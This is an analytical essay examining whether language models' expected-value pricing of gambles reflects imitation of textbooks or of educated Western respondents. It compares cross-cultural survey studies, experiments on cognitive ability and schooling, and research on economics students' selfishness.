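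In several countries the only participating institution taught economics or business. Norway's students attended the Norwegian School of Economics, and Romania's attended the Bucharest Academy of Economic Studies. Croatia's sample came from a business college and Vietnam's from the Foreign Trade University. All four were among the 53 countries where people were on average risk averse over gains.

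Enrolment is a weak measure of what someone has learned, and many of these students may not have reached a course on decisions under risk. The survey also asked about imaginary money, which gave them little reason to be careful. Even so, studying economics doesn't by itself lead people to value gambles at their expected value. If models learned to do this from economics, they more likely learned it from worked solutions than from the choices of economics students.

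### Why Tanzania came out nearest

Erdem and Ashok's most surprising result is that the models' answers resembled those of Tanzanian students more than those from any other country. They suggest that the East African raters who take part in post-training may be the cause. If so, the models would be imitating educated people outside the West, whereas the cultural-skew explanation usually holds that they imitate educated Westerners.

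The result comes from grouping countries and models by how similar their answers were. Erdem and Ashok measured the correlation between pairs of 14-answer sets. They also used principal component analysis to condense the 14 answers into a few combined scores, then sorted the countries and models into three groups. One group contained the models and Tanzania, another contained only Georgia, and the third contained all the other countries.

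Tanzania grouped with the models because of its first combined score, which accounts for 48% of the variation and consists mainly of the eight gamble prices. High prices alone would be enough to put a country near the models. Students in poorer countries tend to accept more risk than those in richer ones, so Tanzania's high score can be explained without involving AI companies.

Tanzania's answers about losses also bring it closer to the models. According to a 2018 summary of *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion*, a paper on the INTRA data by Wang, Rieger and Hens, Tanzanians wanted a possible gain to be only about as large as the possible loss, as most of the models did. The average across countries was twice the possible loss, and Georgia's was 7.5 times, which helps explain why Georgia ended up alone. But Luxembourg and Bosnia had about the same ratio as Tanzania and were not grouped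 with the models, which again suggests that the gamble prices are the main reason Tanzania was.

High prices don't necessarily match expected values. The published averages and standard deviations imply that, with the seven models excluded, no country's median for the $10,000 gamble was above roughly $2,700, less than half of what the models would pay. For the 60% chance of $100, one country's median was $88.33, far above the expected value of $60. The results table doesn't identify that country. If it was Tanzania, its students were overpaying for the gamble, and their answers don't suggest that they were calculating its expected value.

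The comparison also didn't include a hypothetical respondent who always answers with the expected value. On the eight pricing questions, such a respondent would have matched the median model exactly. It would almost certainly have been the models' nearest neighbour, with every country much further away. Without it, the nearest neighbour had to be a country, and the result, a country whose students named high prices, shows only that the other countries were further from the models.

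The suggestion about raters also has weaknesses. The best-documented East African workers in Erdem and Ashok's account are Kenyans who labelled toxic text for OpenAI, and that work does not teach a model how to value a lottery. No Kenyan university took part in INTRA. The models also came from three companies, including DeepSeek in China, and raters' personal attitudes would have had to push all of them to exactly the same dollar amounts. Erdem and Ashok acknowledge that nobody can trace the similarity to training without seeing the training data.

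The paper's counts of models and countries are also inconsistent, which makes the ranking less certain. It mentions seven models, but the abstract names six and the grouping exercise covers six, including GPT-4.1, which the abstract omits. It reports 53 countries in its table, 48 in one chart, and 42 in another, so countries that were closer to the models than Tanzania may have dropped out. None of this affects the gamble prices, which anyone can check against the questions.

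### When models choose instead of naming a price

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict or simulate people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to expected value than to people's actual choices. These models are now old, but the study raised the still relevant possibility that a model could learn an overly rational picture of human choice from ordinary writing, even without textbooks. When people interpret others' behaviour, they also tend to assume it is rational, and the models' interpretations correlated strongly with theirs.

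*Behavioral Economics of AI*, by Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin, is the main evidence on the other side. They gave twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions from the psychology of decision-making, and collected 100 answers to each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses. Ten were about beliefs, where probability theory gives a correct answer. One of these tests for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

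On preferences, the more advanced models were more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, the larger Claude 3 Opus to four, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five. On beliefs, the more advanced models were less like people, as the table shows for Google's models.

| Model | Belief questions answered correctly, out of 10 |
|---|---|
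| Gemini 1.0 Pro (older) | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (newer, small) | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (newer, large) | 10 |

The trend in beliefs is expected if better models calculate better. The trend in preferences is harder to reconcile with the gamble prices, because a model that chooses by expected value should do so here too.

Looking closely at the questions resolves part of the conflict. One of them, from a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two scenarios. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a coin toss for another $1,000 and a sure gain of another $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a coin toss that may lose $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first and the coin toss in the second.

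Both options have an expected value of $1,500, so a risk-neutral chooser would be indifferent and would need some other reason to choose. Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the sure amount both times, as a risk-averse maximiser of expected utility would. A model that valued every gamble in Erdem and Ashok's survey at its expected value could still give the human answer here.

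The form of the question may also matter. The models that stuck to expected value were naming a price, and Horton and colleagues also found that capable models mostly price gambles at expected value. Buchanan and Foster's twelve models had to choose between two investments, and all were risk averse, as were the models in a cross-cultural lottery experiment. Models may be more likely to calculate when naming a price, and to rely on a vaguer preference for safety when choosing between two options. This is a guess, because nobody has yet put the same gambles to the same models in both forms. The studies also tested different models. Those in *Behavioral Economics of AI* date from 2024 or earlier, whereas Erdem and Ashok included reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that reasoning and conversational models treat risk differently.

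It is also unclear whether a human-like answer comes from imitating people. Kahneman and Tversky's questions appear in many textbooks and articles, usually next to the percentage of people who chose each option, so a model could have memorised the popular answer. Bini and colleagues instead suspect that models became more human-like because developers relied more on human ratings, but they did not test this.

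Memorised answers can't fully explain this trend, because a similar one appeared in a task with unfamiliar material. The six models, out of twelve, that could read images viewed price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. People invest more in stocks whose good days stand out on the chart. The larger models' investments followed this pattern more closely than the smaller models' did, although on one of the two measures the difference was not statistically significant for OpenAI's models.

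Prompting models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility increased rational answers to the preference questions by only 4.3%. Adding a four-step procedure for computing expected utility did not help.

Bini and colleagues then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings to the rational-investor instruction and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions most closely related to those findings, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. The researchers attributed this to information overload. Describing how people choose may also make a model more likely to choose that way, even with a warning.

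## Which people do models resemble?

People differ so much between societies that a "human-like" model must resemble some of them more than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared a GPT model from OpenAI with 94,278 people in 65 countries and found that its answers were closest to those of people in rich Western countries. Much of the argument that models are culturally skewed goes back to this result, but it concerned values and styles of thinking, and there is less evidence about economic choices.

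### Values and thinking style

The human answers came from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults about subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. Atari and colleagues put each question to GPT 1,000 times and kept 262 questions after cleaning the data. They then calculated the correlation between GPT's average answers and each country's average answers across those questions.

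They compared these correlations with a scale of cultural distance from the United States, published by Muthukrishna and colleagues in 2020. The scale adapts a measure from population genetics, comparing how common each survey answer is in two countries instead of how common each gene variant is in two populations. In the 49 countries with data on both, the correlation between the two was −0.70, so GPT tended to match people less well the further their country was culturally from the United States. The countries whose answers were most similar to GPT's were the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar.

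The result is strong, but the "educated" and "rich" parts of WEIRD may explain it better than "Western" does. Across countries, GPT's fit had a correlation of 0.85 with both the United Nations' Human Development Index and income per person.

GPT was also an outlier. When the researchers condensed the answers into a set of combined scores, GPT fell outside the human range on two of the first four. Its answers were closest to those of Western respondents but did not quite match those from any country.

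A second test measured thinking style. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. Across 20 such triads, GPT answered most like people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This result could still come from textbooks, because dictionaries and school biology also sort things by category.

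GPT's answers to the survey's questions about economic values followed a similar pattern. But Atari and colleagues did not ask GPT to price a gamble or share money, and an opinion about how an economy should work doesn't determine what someone would pay for a lottery ticket. The country that models most resemble can also differ between the two kinds of question. On gambles, the models tested by Erdem and Ashok were closest to Tanzania.

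Such results can also depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested models with established cultural questionnaires and a simulated hiring task, and found that small changes in method could greatly change the conclusion about which culture a model matched. Asking the same question 1,000 times doesn't protect against this, because every repetition uses the same wording.

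### Which Americans a model invests like

*AI and Perception Biases in Investments* (Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an economic version of the claim. For the study, 1,272 Americans rated stocks, bonds and cash from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and GPT-4 produced 1,350 sets of answers. For 150 of those sets, the prompt did not specify what kind of person was answering. The table compares the average ratings from those 150 sets with some of the human averages. In the table, "young" means under 39 and a high income is above about $54,000.

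| Respondents | Stocks | Bonds | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Young men with high incomes | 4.20 | 3.67 | 2.87 |
| Older women with low incomes | 3.52 | 3.56 | 3.28 |
| GPT-4, no traits specified | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The researchers divided the human respondents into eight groups by gender, age and income, and matched each GPT-4 run to the group most likely to have given its ratings. Young people with high incomes accounted for 83% of the matches (55% men and 28% women), though they made up only about a quarter of the respondents.

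These runs did not quite show GPT-4's default choices, because the prompt told it to imagine being an online survey participant and asked for that person's age, gender and income. The share was still 79% when the prompt left out "online", a word that might suggest someone young.

Imitation of finance textbooks could also explain these ratings. GPT-4 rated stocks above bonds and bonds above cash, and textbooks teach that long-run returns follow the same order. It also rated stocks and bonds higher than any of the eight human groups did. If GPT-4 were imitating young, rich Americans, its rating for stocks would be near 4, but it was 4.6. The matching included no textbook investor, so every run had to match some group of people. The same weakness produced the Tanzania result.

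The model's reasons don't settle whether it imitates textbooks or respondents, since both GPT-4 and people wrote mostly about risk and return. Its consistency looks less like imitation of people. When it compared the investments in pairs, its preferences formed a proper ranking 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% for people. Most people with circular preferences were indifferent between at least two options, and their explanations often mentioned knowing little about finance.

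Fedyk and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 simply favoured high-growth investments or was copying young, rich people. They added 5, 10 or 20 example answers to the prompt, each giving a person's age, income and rating, but they reversed the ratings. A young, rich person who had rated stocks "very positive" now rated them "very negative". The researchers reasoned that GPT-4 would still favour high-growth investments if that was its own preference, but would turn against stocks if it was copying young, rich people. With 20 examples, more than half of the runs matched older people with low incomes, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4 had been copying a type of person.

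The experiment doesn't establish this. All eight human groups rated stocks above 3, the neutral rating, on average. If the simulated people in the examples did too, reversing their ratings would have made most of the ratings negative, whatever the person's age or income. GPT-4 could then have rated stocks low by copying the mostly low ratings in the examples. A control with the same reversed ratings but no ages or incomes would have tested this possibility.

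Newer evidence suggests a resemblance to Americans. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative American sample pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

A model can achieve this apparently close resemblance just by picking the popular option. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first life. A model that always picks it agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The result shows that GPT-5.4 often picks the option most people prefer, but because the comparison includes only Americans, it can't show that the model resembles them more than it resembles people from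 other countries.

### Imitating a person on request

In the other 1,200 runs, Fedyk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a gender, an age range and an income range. Its average ratings then correlated at 0.73 with those of the matching human groups, and the researchers conclude that the bias disappears. Some of that correlation exists only because people and GPT-4 both prefer stocks to cash. Within a single type of investment, the correlation was 0.78 for stocks, 0.77 for cash and 0.58 for bonds. Correlation also doesn't measure the level of the ratings, so it would have been the same if GPT-4 had rated everything half a point too high for every group.

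Whom a model resembles by default is a separate question from how well it imitates a person described in the prompt. A model that answers like a young Californian by default might still imitate a retired farmer well, while another might imitate the farmer badly and take its default choices from a textbook. Much of the research on culture and economic preferences measures imitation, but only default resemblance bears directly on where default choices come from.

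The largest such study is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, a 2026 preprint that reran Falk and colleagues' 76-country Global Preference Survey with language models. Researchers used seven models, one of them in two versions, to try to predict the answers of about 70,000 of the original respondents in 74 countries. Each prompt described one respondent by age, gender, self-rated maths skill, region and country, usually in the local language. The model then answered the survey questions one at a time, without seeing its earlier answers.

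For each country, the researchers calculated the correlation between how patient, for example, a model predicted people to be and how patient they were. The table shows how often that correlation was positive, averaged over the eight set-ups.

| Preference | Countries with a positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk taking | 98.7% |
| Patience | 97.3% |
| Altruism | 92.5% |
| Willingness to punish unfairness | 85.3% |
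| Willingness to return favours | 83.3% |
| Trust | 50.7% |

Most of the positive correlations were very weak. When a model predicted that one person would score a point higher than another, the real difference averaged only 0.09 points. Once the researchers controlled for gender, age and maths skill, it fell to 0.02. The only other trait in the prompts was where the person lived, so location barely improved the predictions.

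For trust, the models did no better than chance. The survey measures trust by asking how far people assume that others have only the best intentions. Among the real respondents, those who rated their own maths skill higher were slightly more trusting. Four set-ups, including GPT-4o and both Gemini models, predicted the reverse, and their correlation was positive in fewer than half of the countries. These models seem to have relied on a stereotype that clever people are sceptical.

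The models exaggerated other differences too. Women scored 0.10 points higher than men on altruism in the real survey, but 0.42 points higher in GPT-4o's predictions. Each extra point of maths skill was associated with 0.05 more risk taking among people, but 0.18 to 0.24 more in the models' predictions. A model could have learned such exaggerations from writing about women or mathematicians, which need not match how either group chooses.

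Agreement was worse when the researchers compared whole countries. GPT-4o, the best of the eight set-ups, reproduced 13 of 35 published findings about national differences, and GPT-4o-mini reproduced one. In the human data, for example, people in richer countries tend to be more patient, with a correlation of 0.63 between average patience and income per person. For the models, this correlation ranged from −0.29 to 0.29 and was clearly positive in only two set-ups.

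The models predicted individuals somewhat better in richer countries, as cultural skew would lead one to expect, but a country ten times as rich as another had a correlation only about 0.02 higher. The number of internet users in a country made no clear difference to this correlation. That counts somewhat against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a model learns most about the people who write most online, although the number of users is a poor measure of how much of a country's writing ends up in training data.

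The predictions also varied much less than real people's answers. Within a country, a model gave on average only about a quarter as many distinct scores as people there did, and only about a tenth as many for altruism. Some of this narrowing was inevitable because the prompts differed in only a few traits. The narrowing also means that the models predicted something closer to the answer of a typical person of each kind than the range of answers real people gave.

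### The same models in four cities

In a smaller study, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used actual choices between gambles from lottery experiments with 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They then had GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, play the part of each respondent, given that person's city, age, gender, education and income.

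The researchers summarised the choices with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

where x is the payoff and r measures risk aversion. A risk-neutral person has an r of 0, and a higher r means more caution. The table gives the averages.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
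| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

The models were more risk averse than people in seven of the eight comparisons, all except o1-mini in Hong Kong. The gaps are large in money terms. One of the Hong Kong gambles paid either 50 or 2,000 with equal probability, for an expected value of 1,025. Someone with the city's average human r would accept as little as about 470 for certain instead, compared with about 130 at GPT-4o's r and about 660 at o1-mini's.

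These were not default choices either, because the prompts gave the models a persona and told them to compare the options' expected values. Comparing expected values should have pushed r towards 0, which makes GPT-4o's caution more surprising.

If the models had learned mainly from Western people, they should have imitated the Sydney sample best. GPT-4o's estimate was furthest from the human one in Sydney and closest in Nanjing. Most cities used different gambles, so not all of these gaps are comparable, but Sydney and Hong Kong used the same nine gambles, with amounts 100 times larger in Hong Kong. GPT-4o fitted slightly better in Hong Kong and o1-mini slightly better in Sydney. Neither model fitted the Western city substantially better, although the Sydney figure is uncertain because the sample had only 64 people.

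### What a change of language can show

Song and colleagues also repeated the Hong Kong and Nanjing simulations in Chinese. In all four comparisons, the models' answers moved further from those of the real respondents. They should have moved closer if the models had learned Chinese speakers' attitudes from Chinese text. The largest change was in GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing, which rose from 0.357 to 0.951, compared with a human figure of 0.130.

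Song and colleagues suggest that the models, trained mostly on English, miss cultural cues in Chinese. The models could also have been worse at following instructions or comparing gambles in Chinese, for reasons unrelated to culture. The changes don't suggest a single "Chinese" attitude to risk, because three of the estimates shifted toward more caution and the fourth toward less. Language is also a rough proxy for culture. The sample Chinese prompt used simplified characters, which are standard in Nanjing, while people in Hong Kong mostly read traditional ones.

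If a model chooses differently when the same problem is put in another language, something other than the payoffs and probabilities affected its choice. To count as evidence of culture, the change should also bring the model's choices closer to those of people who speak that language, and the model should handle the task equally well in both languages.

In the virtual Global Preference Survey, GPT-4o-mini answered once in local languages and once entirely in English. In English it reproduced seven of the 35 national findings, compared with one in the local languages. English did worse on trust, with positive correlations in 36.5% of countries, compared with 83.8% in the local languages. But in the local-language run, a programming error made the software treat an answer of 0 on the self-rating questions as missing and repeat the question until the model gave another number. The researchers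 fixed the error before the English run, so it could account for some of the gap.

The link between language and culture is also weak for moral values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one multilingual model for moral and civic judgments in several languages and compared them with answers to the World Values Survey and a similar European survey. The judgments changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the moral differences between countries, and the judgments agreed most with answers from WEIRD countries. A model that carried one set of Western habits into every language, with some variation, would behave this way. Nobody has yet shown the same pattern in models' default choices about gambles and investments.

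## Do educated Western respondents already choose like the textbook?

Suppose that a model values a 60% chance of $100 at $30, when the average person would pay $15. The model might be imitating educated people, who tend to take more risks than others, or it might be imitating textbooks, since $30 is closer to the gamble's expected value of $60. Both explanations fit because education tends to move people toward the textbook answer. The direction in which a model differs from the average person therefore can't show which it imitates, but the size of the difference might, if we know how far education and a Western background move people.

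### Schooling and consistency

Some of the best figures on the consistency of a general population's choices come from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013, published in the American Economic Review in 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population. Each person made 25 decisions online, moving a pointer along a budget line to divide points between two accounts. At the end, the computer randomly picked one decision and one of its two accounts, and paid €0.25 for each point in that account. Chen and colleagues later gave GPT-3.5 the same kind of risk task.

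The average consistency score was 0.881, which means that budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average to remove all contradictions. The table shows how much the scores differed between groups with the other traits held constant.

| Comparison | Gap in consistency score |
|---|---|
| Under 35 over 65 and above | 0.051 |
| High over low income | 0.033 |
| High over low education | 0.026 |
| Men over women | 0.024 |

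These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. *Decisionmaking Quality* (Silverman 2015), a set of slides by one of the researchers, reports that the scores had a standard deviation of 0.141. The education gap is less than a fifth of that, and all the measured traits together explained only about 7% of the variation.

Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those that scored one standard deviation higher also had 15–19% more wealth. This is only a correlation, and it fits poorly with the supermarket study in China, where consistency in an experiment did not carry over to the shop. But it means a model could become somewhat more consistent by imitating wealthy people, whatever their schooling.

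Even the groups most likely to choose consistently did not do so perfectly. Adding up the coefficients in Silverman's slides for a single man under 35 with a high level of education, a paid job and an income in the top bracket gives a predicted score of about 0.97. In an earlier laboratory experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954, and about a third scored 0.95 or less. They faced 50 budgets instead of 25, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

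People did much worse on a stricter test. Because the two accounts were equally likely to pay, it shouldn't matter which is called the first. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and scored all 50 choices together. The average score fell to 0.733. Taking fewer points in the cheaper account than in the more expensive one, for example, lowers a person's score. That is a mistake for cautious and bold people alike, because the same money could have bought a better gamble.

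Consistency and risk neutrality were also nearly unrelated. The correlation between a person's consistency score and their willingness to take risks was 0.113, so a model that imitated the most consistent people would take only slightly more risk than one that imitated everyone.

The Dutch figures don't show whether schooling causes consistency, or whether the schooling has to be Western. An experiment in Malawi, which Kim, Choi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018, bears on both questions. According to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the researchers picked classrooms at random in 33 public secondary schools in 2012. They gave the girls in those classrooms a year's tuition and fees plus a small stipend, worth about $70 per girl in total. Four years later, girls from supported and unsupported classrooms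 divided money between safer and riskier options, and between earlier and later dates.

Among girls who had been in ninth grade, those who received support scored 3.3 percentage points higher for risk and 3.1 points higher for time, an improvement of about 4% from a score of roughly 0.83. Girls who had been in tenth grade showed no improvement. The support had also helped the ninth-graders more at school, making them 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out. Better decisions therefore appeared in the group whose schooling improved, which supports a causal effect, though a result found in only one of two grades is fragile. Across both grades, the programme did not change total years of schooling.

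The gain in Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, is about as large as the gap between Dutch respondents with high and low education. If it is real, schooling can have this effect on people who aren't Western. This doesn't fully separate schooling from Western influence, because a school in Malawi may also pass on some Western habits.

An English study found no such effect. In 1972 England raised its minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born after 1 September 1957. *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* compared 2,700 people born shortly before or after that date, who each made 25 risky choices for money. The extra schooling had affected their qualifications and incomes but not the quality of their decisions. Together, the two results make it hard to argue that schooling has a large effect on decision quality anywhere, though a year of secondary school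 may matter more where fewer people get one.

Comparing top students in different countries holds education roughly constant and varies the culture. Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023), in *The Development Gap in Economic Rationality of Future Elites*, gave risky choices to elite students in the United States and Africa. Most students in both groups chose broadly as if they were maximizing some utility function, but the Americans scored substantially higher on economic rationality. This gap was much smaller than the gap on a standard test of cognitive ability. An earlier version, *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), had reported very small or no significant differences between the American students and those at the University of Dar es Salaam. The later wording should take precedence, but the change suggests that the size of the gap depends on how one measures it.

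### Ability, nationality and caution

Education and ability might still bring people closer to expected value, even if they do little for consistency. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues tested this in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (2010) with about 1,000 adults in their homes across Germany. They measured ability with two 90-second tasks, matching symbols to digits and naming as many animals as possible. Then 452 people chose between a lottery with an even chance of €300 or nothing and sure amounts that rose from €0 to €190 in steps of €10. One participant in seven received the money.

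The lottery's expected value was €150, but the median person valued it at €80. About 78% were risk averse, 9% were risk seeking, and the remaining 13% or so were risk neutral to within one step of the list.

People with higher ability were more willing to take risks. Those who scored one standard deviation higher switched to the sure amount about 1.25 steps (€12.50) later, a 15.3% increase in the median person's certainty equivalent. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the list, because three-quarters of its sure amounts were below €150. Someone who switched at random would usually look risk averse, so if less able people chose more carelessly, they would seem more cautious than they were.

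Higher ability moved the whole range of answers upward but did not make people more likely to choose exactly at expected value. On the symbol task, only about 3% more people in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter switched at the risk-neutral point. Dohmen and colleagues conclude that higher-ability people were not simply better at understanding expected value or using it as a rule. The question isn't settled, because they also cite a study of Chilean high-school students in which higher test scores were associated with risk neutrality over small sums.

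They suggest, among other mechanisms, that more able people find it easier to see a single gamble as a small part of their lifetime wealth. Rabin's argument shows that someone who evaluates a small gamble this way has almost no reason to be cautious. A person could therefore move towards the textbook's price without having read the textbook or multiplied payoffs by their probabilities.

Another 500 people chose between €100 today and a larger sum in a year. The median person required a return of between 27.5% and 30% to wait. A one-standard-deviation increase in ability reduced the required return by 14.6%, or about four percentage points. The language models that Erdem and Ashok tested required a return of only 5%, or $105 in a year instead of $100 now. Higher ability moves people toward the models here too, but it would take an increase of about six standard deviations to reach 5%.

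In the Global Preference Survey of 76 countries, Falk and colleagues found that the ten most patient populations were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, while the ten most risk-tolerant were all in the Middle East or Africa. Within countries, though, people who rated their own maths skill more highly were both more patient and more willing to take risks.

Patience therefore barely helps distinguish the explanations, because a Western background, mathematical ability and the interest rates in finance exercises would all make a model more patient. Risk tolerance is more informative. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) offered real money to 2,939 students in 30 countries and found that those in poorer countries tolerated substantially more risk on average than those in rich ones. All were university students, so the difference was not between educated and uneducated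 people. A model that had picked up the attitudes of Western students should put a lower price on gambles than the average student worldwide does, but the models put a far higher price on them.

The differences between countries are also modest compared with those between neighbours, as the table of Falk and colleagues' results shows.

| Preference | Share of variation between countries | Share within countries |
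|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 91.0% |

Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, but the researchers think it highly unlikely that error alone explains why people vary more within countries than between them. For risk taking, differences between countries account for 9% of the variation, so country averages have a standard deviation of √0.09 = 0.3, where 1 is the standard deviation among all individuals. In a country that is one standard deviation of country averages above the mean, the average person is therefore more willing to take risks than the average person elsewhere by less than a third of the standard deviation among individuals. If a model's training data came entirely from one country, we would expect its attitude to risk to shift by about that much.

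### Do economics students keep more for themselves?

Economics students stand between the two explanations. They are educated people, many of them in Western countries, and they have read the textbooks.

Their prices for gambles in the 53-country survey were nevertheless far below expected value. l'Haridon and Vieider, who describe the respondents as economics students, object to how the survey measured risk attitudes. Buyers can lose what they pay, so asking for a price adds a possible loss to every gamble, and people dislike losses. This probably explains part of the difference between the students, who bid a quarter of the expected value, and the German adults, who took a sure amount of about half the expected value. The German figure is therefore the fairer comparison for a model's.

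In *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019) trace the claim that economics students are more self-interested than others to papers by Marwell and Ames (1981), Carter and Irons (1991) and Frank and colleagues (1993). The psychologist Adam Grant, reviewing this literature, quotes researchers who found the meaning of fairness "somewhat alien" to one group of economics students.

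The difference in actual donations is smaller than that remark suggests. Grant reports figures for more than 28,000 students in Switzerland, who could give money to help students in need. Of the economics students, 62% gave at least once, compared with 69% of the others. So most economics students gave money to help strangers, which the purely self-interested agent never does.

The dispute is over whether the seven-point gap arises because economics courses make students more selfish or because selfish students choose economics. In the Swiss data, 71% of future economics students gave before their first lecture, compared with 75% of the others, so four points of the gap were there before any teaching. The courses might account for the other three, although giving also fell among students who took no economics courses.

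Frey and Meier (2003) also studied contributions outside the laboratory and attributed differences between students to selection. Students of political economy were no more selfish than the average student. Business students were more selfish, but they had been before they enrolled. Economics students became somewhat less willing to contribute during their studies, but medical and veterinary students' willingness fell by more.

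More recent evidence also suggests that studying economics does not make students more selfish. In *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) followed students in four intermediate microeconomics courses. They compared changes in each course's students with changes in other students over the same period, a difference-in-differences design that accounts for differences present at the start. They found no discernible effect on self-interest, or on how selfish students expected others to be, regardless of the course's content. However, the sample came from one American university, a semester may be too short to change how selfish people are, and students in intermediate courses have usually already studied models of self-interested behavior.

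Economics students may behave selfishly mainly in experiments. Conversable Economist's *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person?* (2014) suggests that studying economics may make people more willing to admit to selfishness, or to act on it in small classroom games, without changing what they do elsewhere. A student who has just learned the "right" way to play a game may play it that way in an experiment because the experiment looks like an exercise. A language model could respond similarly, since a prompt that describes a sharing game looks much like the games in textbooks and papers.

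But if models were doing this, GPT-3.5 and most of the models in the Charness and Rabin games should have kept more for themselves than they did. Neither the textbook's selfish agent nor the slightly less generous economics student matches those models well.

### How far imitation can go

These results provide a test of the cultural-skew explanation. If a model imitates a group of people, its default choices should be about as far from the average person's as the group's are. Where even the most educated groups fall well short of the textbook, a model that imitates them should move only part of the way towards it.

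Consistency scores do little to distinguish imitation of textbooks from imitation of educated respondents. Educated groups average below 1, but a quarter of the Dutch adults in Silverman's slides scored 0.998 or higher, at least as high as GPT-3.5's average in the standard risk task. How the task is presented also matters more than education. The American sample that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 0.98 for risk, about 0.10 above the Dutch average, while the gap between Dutch education groups was 0.026. A model's near-perfect score could therefore come from imitating careful people.

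The gap between educated respondents and the textbook is much larger for gamble prices. The table compares these prices as a share of expected value, using Dohmen and colleagues' estimate of €12.50 for each standard deviation of ability.

| Chooser | Gamble | Price or certainty equivalent, as a share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Students in 53 countries, average of country medians | 60% chance of $100 | 25% |
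| Median German adult | 50% chance of €300 | 53% |
| German adult, ability one standard deviation higher (estimate) | 50% chance of €300 | 62% |
| German adult, ability two standard deviations higher (estimate) | 50% chance of €300 | 70% |
| Median language model | 60% chance of $100 | 100% |

About one person in 40 is at least two standard deviations above average, and even at that level the estimate covers less than half of the distance from €80 to €150. Covering all of it would take 5.6 standard deviations, a level that about one person in a hundred million reaches in a normal distribution. A linear extrapolation that far is unreliable, but it shows that a model can't plausibly have reached expected value by imitating people who are merely cleverer or better educated than average.

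About 13% of the German sample was risk neutral, so a model that imitated the whole sample would give the expected value in roughly one answer out of eight, but the models' median answers matched it almost every time. Imitation could explain this only if training picked out the risk-neutral minority and ignored nearly everyone else. Favoring the answers of able people wouldn't do that, because they were not significantly more likely to be risk neutral.

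L'Haridon and Vieider found that students in all 30 countries tolerated less risk as the probability of winning rose, so models that imitate people should also show this pattern. The models instead priced gambles at exactly their expected value whether the chance of winning was 10%, 60% or 90%. This evidence is less clear than the evidence on the overall level, because the human prices in the 53-country survey don't clearly show the pattern either.

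Cultural skew alone therefore doesn't fully explain the exact expected-value answers. A defender of that explanation can reply that a model learns how educated people choose from text by and about them, and may imitate an exaggerated picture of them. Some evidence supports this. Liu, Geng and colleagues found that models predicted people's choices would be closer to expected value than they really were. In the virtual version of the Global Preference Survey, models also overstated the link between maths skill and risk taking by a factor of roughly four to five.

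An exaggeration that large could easily account for the gap. If a model overstated the German effect of ability as much, it would price the €300 lottery at about €125 to €140 for a person one standard deviation above average, and at €170 to €200 for a person two standard deviations above. The second range is well above the expected value of €150. This is a problem for the reply, because exaggeration gives a model no reason to stop at the expected value. The models' prices matched it exactly, so the educated person they imitate would have to multiply the prize by its probability.

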